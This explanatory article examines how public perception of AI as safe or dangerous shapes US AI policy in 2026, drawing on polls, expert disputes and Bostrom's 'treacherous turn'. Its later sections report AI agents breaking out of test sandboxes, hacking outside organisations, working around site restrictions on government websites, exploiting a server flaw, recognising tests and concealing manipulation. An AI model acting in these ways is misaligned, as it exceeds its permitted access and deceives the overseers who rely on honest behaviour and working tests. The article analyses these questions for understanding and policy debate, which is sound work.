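# Public perception of AI as safe or dangerous and its effect on the politics of AI risk

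## How public perception could matter to AI policy

Public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people who do not build the technology believe about its abilities, benefits and dangers. A common argument in AI politics is that governments have little reason to regulate AI or fund safety research while people see it as harmless, and that politicians gain both a motive and an opportunity to act if people come to see it as dangerous.

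The United States in 2026 fits this argument badly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. In the same poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Yet Congress had passed no general AI safety law, and two months later AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that legislators still had no consensus on what such a law should contain. They had acted on narrower matters, and the defence act for 2026 includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

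In May 2023, 61% of Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The two questions are worded differently, but a majority seems to have held a belief like this for more than three years, and no general AI law has followed.

### From perception to law

The argument is easier to test as a chain of causes. Experience and messages shape people's perception of AI, which shapes how worried they are about it and how much the issue matters to them. Together, these affect politicians' incentives, which in turn affect laws and budgets. Any step can fail while the others hold, so the absence of a law despite public worry does not refute the whole chain.

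Public perception of AI could change through experience, such as using a chatbot at work, losing a commission to one, or reading that an AI system has broken into a company's computers. It could also change through messages from companies, campaigners, officials and journalists. Neither will change the perception of people who have already made up their minds, and experience will not change it if it has no bearing on the danger in question. For example, a user learns little from a helpful chatbot about how a far more capable system would behave. Opinion seems to have been fairly settled by 2026. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) escaped a test at the developer OpenAI and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a rival developer, with a public warning about extinction. Yet in October,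 about the same share of voters feared that AI could get out of control as in August 2025. The incidents do not seem to have changed many people's minds, though they may have made people surer of their views or more willing to vote on them.

People can worry about AI without voting on it, so it helps to distinguish concern from salience. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about AI. Salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others, especially when they vote. A woman who tells a pollster that AI terrifies her but chooses her senator based on grocery prices has high concern, but the issue has almost no salience for her. Her neighbour thinks AI is mostly useful but votes out a councillor who approved a data centre at the end of their road. AI, or at least the data centre, is highly salient to him. A politician who looked only at concern would misjudge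 how AI affects both of their votes.

By the midterm elections of November 2026, the salience of AI was no longer obviously low. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills could have given that answer without considering AI safety.

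The evidence is firmer that people who see AI as dangerous also want it regulated. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals, which differed in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Respondents favoured the proposals that prioritised safety by 12 percentage points, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg judged that, of the major powers' current approaches, the American one was the least consistent with what the public wants, including American respondents.

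The experiment supports the causal claim that a safety goal makes a proposal more popular. The link between perceived risk and demand for safety is only a correlation, because researchers can't assign respondents a level of fear as they assign them a proposal to read. The experiment also doesn't measure salience, because respondents give up nothing by choosing a proposal on a screen.

A politician has an incentive to act on AI when enough voters will reward action or punish delay. To do either, voters need some idea of whom to hold responsible, and Americans are divided on this. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In an NBC News survey from early March, voters had little faith in either party's handling of AI (Washington Times, 2026). A party gains little by raising an issue on which voters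 trust it no more than its rival. Other aims can also outweigh public worry. President Donald Trump regards fast AI development as vital to competing with China. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

Congressional procedure can hold up even legislators who want to act on AI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI act. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September none of the bills that had cleared committee in July had reached the House floor. The part on catastrophic risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given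 time) was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Democrats then won both chambers in November, but Trump remains president and can veto what they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted reports that incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Public funding for safety research has to pass through similar committees.

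Public hostility did become law, and quickly, where voters could legislate directly. In the same election, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. These measures did not regulate the behaviour of the AI models inside the data centres.

Politicians who describe AI as dangerous may create the public concern they appear to be answering, and officials may write rules on expert advice while the public pays no attention. The fact that a law followed public alarm is therefore weak evidence on its own that the alarm produced it.

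### Frames and beliefs

Much of the messaging about AI uses one of two frames, or ways of presenting a subject that emphasize some features over others. The benign frame stresses AI's benefits or ordinariness and leaves its dangers in the background. A typical example is supporters' claim, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, that AI could boost productivity, speed up scientific discovery and transform industries from healthcare to finance. The harm frame stresses present damage (jobs, children, bias) or future damage (loss of control). The researcher who left Anthropic used a stark version of it when he wrote, as quoted by WLRN, that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

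A frame emphasizes some claims over others, and those claims may be true or false. AI could speed up medical progress and still lead to catastrophe. One person can use both frames. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI models, and has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP.

People who are not afraid of AI may think it is weak (it cannot do very much), harmless (it does no serious damage, whatever it can do), or controllable (people can direct it and stop it). These beliefs are easy to confuse, but the three properties do not always go together. A crude program that wrongly rejects claims for sickness benefit is weak but harmful, while a fighter jet is powerful and dangerous but controlled by its pilot.

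Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is perhaps the best-known sceptic of AI catastrophe. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His reasons combine two of the beliefs, that AI is weak and that it can be controlled. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), which could stop being true as the systems improve. He also said that AI development under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. That claim could hold however much AI improves, but it assumes that somebody sets the standards.

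Policy preferences can depend on both how powerful people think AI is and whether they think it can be controlled. Someone who thinks AI is weak can reasonably want to wait before regulating it, while someone who thinks it is powerful but controllable may want strict rules for whoever controls it. Poll questions usually cover only one of these beliefs. For example, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 67% of Americans agree that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately cannot control. This question concerns control, and a respondent could agree while thinking that today's AI is not very capable.

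### The risks in dispute

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include everyday accidents, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Systemic risks are social harms, such as job losses and people relying on AI so heavily that their own judgement suffers.

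Few experts deny that misuse and accidents happen, since both leave victims and records. They disagree mostly about loss of control and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, are among those who take existential risk seriously. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, is comparable to Russian roulette. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%.

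Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is on the same side as LeCun. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He does not mind people discussing it, but he thinks that once the discussion dominates, it does real damage to technological development and to the outlook of young people.

It is harder to say how experts divide overall. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in AI and got 111 answers. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of the respondents must have held both, since the two figures add up to 120%.

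Answers to Field's survey of AI experts tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that their owners can always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but the lack of worry could equally explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The response rate was about 10%, and the safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship programme, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how many experts hold them. It also predates the systems of 2026.

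In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, which would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to do so and a setting that gave it the chance. In September Bengio, as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had set up, said that the Hugging Face breach had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which humans lose control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A failure that engineers later repair could meet that definition and still fall well short of the one in the February review.

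LeCun blamed the summer's incidents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test their systems (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees. Its default interpretation is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity, but its more serious worry is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better containment would fix the problem LeCun describes, but if the panel's worry is justified, containment may stop working once agents can understand it and plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

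## Why a risky technology can look safe before it causes harm

An AI system that has done little harm so far may be safe, or it may be too weak to do serious harm yet. Its record can look the same in both cases. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a story about how a society could misread such a record through a series of steps that each seem sensible to the people taking them.

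### Fewer accidents and the wrong lesson

In Bostrom's story, AI systems start operating trains, cars and military vehicles, and mostly do it well. Occasionally one makes a terrible mistake, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's judgement. Some people call for tighter oversight, others want smarter systems that make fewer mistakes, and a few warn of catastrophe. But the industry has momentum, so it builds the smarter systems, and accidents do become rarer. People conclude from the statistics that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

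In a scenario Bostrom describes, researchers develop a general AI that can improve itself. They test it in a sandbox, and its behaviour gives them more confidence as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects faces several obstacles. Earlier alarmists predicted disasters that never came, while safety has been improving. Large industries want the work to continue, governments consider it vital to their economies and armed forces, and eminent scientists have built careers on it. Researchers have spent most of a century trying to reach this point and will not stop just before they succeed. The AI has also passed its tests, so they release it, which dooms humanity.

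Failed predictions of harm, a falling accident rate and passed tests are all evidence about AI and deserve some weight. Vested interests and past effort are not evidence, because they would push towards release even if the AI were dangerous. Politicians have the least reason to intervene when accidents are rarest, which in Bostrom's story is just before the catastrophe.

In what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn," an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it turns on people without warning and reshapes the world to suit its own goals. In the simplest version, the AI plans this. Its makers would shut it down if they knew its goals, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. But Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might even accept being shut down, and malfunction in some reassuring way, if that led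 engineers to place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

The turn does not require early deceit either. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, making money and showing a "delightful personality". Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A test for deceit before that point would have found nothing, because the AI had nothing to hide.

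The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, just as people find it hard to keep up lies. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the website GreaterWrong, quotes this objection and calls his alternative a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them while people can still correct it. This is a good objection to the idea of a planned turn, but it doesn't address the electrode example, because that AI never faked anything.

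### How much a good record proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that an AI behaves well only while it is weak, and an 80% chance that its good behaviour will last. Let *a* be the chance that it behaves well in any one trial if it is good only while weak, and *b* the chance if its goodness will last. After *n* good trials in a row, the probability that it is good only while weak is:

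0.2 × *a*ⁿ ÷ (0.2 × *a*ⁿ + 0.8 × *b*ⁿ)

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out, and the chance that the AI is good only while weak stays at 20% however many trials it passes. If *a* is 95% and *b* is 99%, an AI that is good only while weak has about an 8% chance of passing fifty trials in a row, compared with about 61% for one that is lastingly good. Fifty passes in a row would then lower the 20% to about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them shows which assumptions matter most.

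| *a* | *b* | Evidence | Probability that the AI is good only while weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 50 good trials | 20% |
| 95% | 99% | 50 good trials | 3% |
| 95% | 99% | 50 good trials, so alike that they amount to one | 19% |
| 100% | 99% | 50 good trials | 29% |
| 95% | 99% | 50 good trials, then a bad one | 14% |

Fifty near-identical trials provide little more evidence than one, because an AI that passes one will pass them all. A perfect record can even make the AI more suspect, as in the row that ends at 29%, because an AI that hides its goals has a reason to avoid the small mistakes that a well-meaning one makes. Failures also count for more than successes. When *a* is 95% and *b* is 99%, one failed trial cancels out about 39 successful ones.

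Goertzel and Bostrom therefore disagree about how differently a safe AI and a dangerous one would behave in the trials people actually run. Goertzel's view implies a wide gap between *a* and *b*, and Bostrom's implies a narrow one or none.

Some evidence suggests that tests of current models are less informative than they look. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model and found signals of manipulation and concealment that its answers did not always reveal. They also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. A model that recognises tests could pass them by behaving well only when tested, so fifty passes might be little stronger evidence of safety than one.

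A test can also become less informative as developers improve their models' results on it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic noted substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but described four newer kinds of failure, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. The progress may be real, but passing the blackmail tests is now weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, since a model with the newer faults might pass them too. Anthropic's own staff do not treat good results as conclusive. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

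### Fire alarms and false alarms

Even people who notice signs of danger may wait for others to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

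Yudkowsky argues that people fail to react to signs of a fire because nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm while glancing at the others, who also seem calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door.

He predicted that nothing would do the same for AGI, because people can always argue about what a sign means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. The public also cannot rely on experts to recognise when a technology is close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped build a working aeroplane two years later. In 1939 the physicist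 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky's essay is about whether AGI is near, not whether it is dangerous, but the fear of looking foolish could discourage warnings of either kind. That fear seems to have held back one columnist, who wrote in DT Next's *Loss of control* in August 2026 that covering AI as an existential threat had seemed premature at best and "scaremongering" at worst. The hacking incidents that July changed the columnist's mind, but they did not work as a fire alarm for everyone. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait.

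A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, a society could practise responding to AI warning signs, but it would first have to agree on which event should trigger which response.

When the harm described in a warning doesn't seem to happen, the next warning is easier to ignore. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed in, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. News outlets called it too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, which can be reasonable even if the harm never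 comes, but sceptics can easily cite the episode as a false alarm because GPT-2 is weak by current standards.

Audiences can also be too quick to count a warning as wrong. Suppose a researcher correctly says before each of ten releases that it carries a 2% chance of disaster. There is about an 82% chance that all ten pass without one. An audience that counts each release without a disaster as a failed prediction will probably dismiss the researcher, even though the estimates were right.

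Some forecasts of harm from AI have been wrong, in both directions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections soon, and that this had not happened. But harm from chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, including what some call "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise.

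### Familiarity and the friendly chatbot

Daily use could make AI seem safe, because people tend to stop fearing things that keep working. The available polling fits this idea. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 40% of frequent users felt more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% felt more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious.

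This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who already like AI have more reason to use it. Money worries could also explain some of it. In the same poll, people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the country's economy were more anxious about AI, and they may have less access to it at work. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving AI tools to randomly chosen people and measuring their fear afterwards.

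Even if using AI makes people less worried about it, it does not seem to turn them against regulation. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved AI wanted more regulation of it, compared with 66% of all Americans.

A chatbot's manner may add to the effect of familiarity. Companies train chatbots to be polite, patient and encouraging, and someone who talks to one every day may come to think of it as kind. But a company would train the same manner into a model that had acquired dangerous goals. Friendliness is therefore about as likely in a dangerous model as in a safe one, so it is almost no evidence of safety. The manner can also break down. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected anyone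 to have.

### The case for trusting the record

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to arguments like Bostrom's in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

They think a good track record is evidence of safety because organisations trust a system with more only after it has performed reliably where little is at stake. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before it had any power. Any system that reached an important job would have passed many increasingly serious tests.

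Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped self-driving car companies succeed, though four companies (Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla) are a small sample. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor also call deception, in which an AI fakes good behaviour, "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception, and the findings of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a model's internals can reveal things its answers do not.

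They also expect society to have time to adapt. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that the effects of more capable AI on the world will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks in between.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this and still worry. Increasingly serious tests are informative if a system that passes one is likely to behave well at the next. The treacherous turn comes at the first level where the AI gains more from misbehaving than from cooperating, and tests at lower levels cannot reproduce this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly objects to the historical comparison, arguing that even if AI's effects have been gradual so far, it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

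Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that a technology can have a good record and still be unsafe. A tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. The tests were misleading even though the tool had no goals to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is much harder than in transport to trace a harm to a product.

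The phrase "normal technology" can make AI seem safe, because people can easily hear "normal" as "harmless". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review recent work, predicted that the label would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained that they do not mean "nothing to see here, move along". They believe AI is powerful but controllable, and they favour resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

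### The record in 2026

Bostrom's story depends on a reassuring safety record, which AI did not have in 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). The resulting rate of about one in 120 million means little, because in most of those transcripts a model presumably had no route to outside systems.

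These four incidents are weak evidence about the models' goals. The exercise was to hack a simulated target, and the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Safe and dangerous models might well have behaved the same way in that situation. The incidents are much better evidence that companies' precautions can fail.

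A report that Anthropic published on 9 October shows more about how models respond to obstacles. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) says most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Models exploited a software flaw, submitted real forms and reached public data without paying for it. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the White House and the agencies, and wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic rated them much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

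Two cases in the October report illustrate the two halves of Bostrom's argument. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on web pages. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. A smarter model might have known better and so been safer. Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. A weaker model could not have misbehaved in this way.

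Other parts of Bostrom's story fit 2026 better. Many people blamed poor engineering and wanted it improved, as in the story's early stages. Industry leaders also attacked the alarmists. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026). But Huang thought the critics were winning, and most Americans had not concluded that smarter AI is safer.

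The incidents led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise their view as well. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The last admission weakens their argument about adoption, since a system can do damage during testing, before anyone trusts it enough to adopt it.

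Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support them on a central point. The misbehaviour came to light while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This looks like Goertzel's stumble, a better outcome than the spotless record Bostrom feared. However, searching transcripts is most likely to find agents that hide their misbehaviour badly or not at all, so it cannot show that none hid it well. Even open misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

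## What people in the United States and Britain say about AI

Polls in the United States and Britain show the public growing more worried as AI improves, whereas in Bostrom's story the public relaxes. In summer 2026 about half of British adults thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and that autumn most Americans said AI worried them. Americans had been less worried a few years earlier, although even then most of them wanted oversight of the technology.

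### Early opinion, 2018 to 2023

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but respondents did not consider AI an especially pressing danger. On average, they put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, compared with 68% for cyberattacks. AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood among 15 global risks. Of 13 problems that AI might cause, respondents rated a critical failure of an AI system least important, though the ratings were close together.

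In April 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT came out, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. In their daily lives, 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

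Other polls from the same months found much more pessimism. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm than good. Rethink Priorities pointed out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind. In a YouGov poll from about the same time as Rethink Priorities' own, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That result is compatible with low daily worry, because people can find a danger alarming when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise.

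### What Americans said in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, clear majorities of Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The 73% is higher than the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, perhaps because Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with, since someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an outcome they consider unlikely.

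Of those 73%, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. A law that punishes criminals who use AI might satisfy a voter who mainly fears misuse, but it would do little about loss of control.

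Most Americans want companies to slow AI development. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share saying "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% of its respondents wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The results probably differ because of the wording, since Quinnipiac's option was a conditional halt that covered only powerful systems.

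Most of the CBS respondents also thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. Since most worried about AI harming people too, at least some must have held both views. Those respondents accept a central claim of the benign frame and a central claim of the harm frame, so a politician can appeal to them with either frame.

Most Americans want AI to be regulated, but many distrust the companies that build it and the politicians who would write the rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. When Navigator Research let people pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, nearly half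 picked independent experts outside government and industry, and a third picked a new federal agency.

### What rose and what did not

Rethink Priorities found that 48% of respondents expected more good than harm from AI, and three years later Quinnipiac found 34%. The 14-point difference isn't a reliable measure of a fall in optimism, because measuring a trend requires repeating the same question in the same words. Rethink Priorities asked about AI in general, while Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives.

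In 2021, 37% of American adults told Pew Research Center that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2026, the figure was 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, during which ChatGPT was released. The hacking incidents that became public in July 2026 cannot explain any of the rise, because Pew had already finished its interviews.

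Younger adults kept growing more worried. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. In 2024, 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. By 2026, 73% did, compared with 71% of all adults.

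Over much the same period, the share of Americans who used chatbots rose from 33% in summer 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but more people still expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. Frequent users are more hopeful, which suggests that using a chatbot may ease an individual's worries. If so, something else has offset this effect across the population.

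Some measures of fear barely changed in the year when AI made the most alarming news. The Reuters/Ipsos figure held steady, and the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good changed little in Quinnipiac's polls between March and September 2026. But the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%, according to Navigator Research. Only 12% wanted less.

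People who already feared AI may have decided during the year that politicians should act on it. But the evidence comes from different pollsters with different samples and starting dates, and none of these figures comes from surveying the same people over time.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about AI oversight in several ways on 10–11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support across eight questions ranged from 59% for federal national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety and security standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

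The institute treats the range as proof that support persists when the wording changes. This is fair about the direction of opinion, since opposition never exceeded 24%. But the eight questions describe different policies, so the 19-point range reflects differences in policy as well as wording. The question that produced the 78% figure also favored standards. The option with standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from evading human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. When the alternative was voluntary government review, which some politicians do propose, support for required review was 65%.

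Two other results from the survey show the problem more clearly because only the alternative to the policy changed. A ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. A ban on local data centres had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the data centre came with safeguards. Campaigners could therefore truthfully report that most voters want to ban more powerful AI, and industry lobbyists that only a fifth do.

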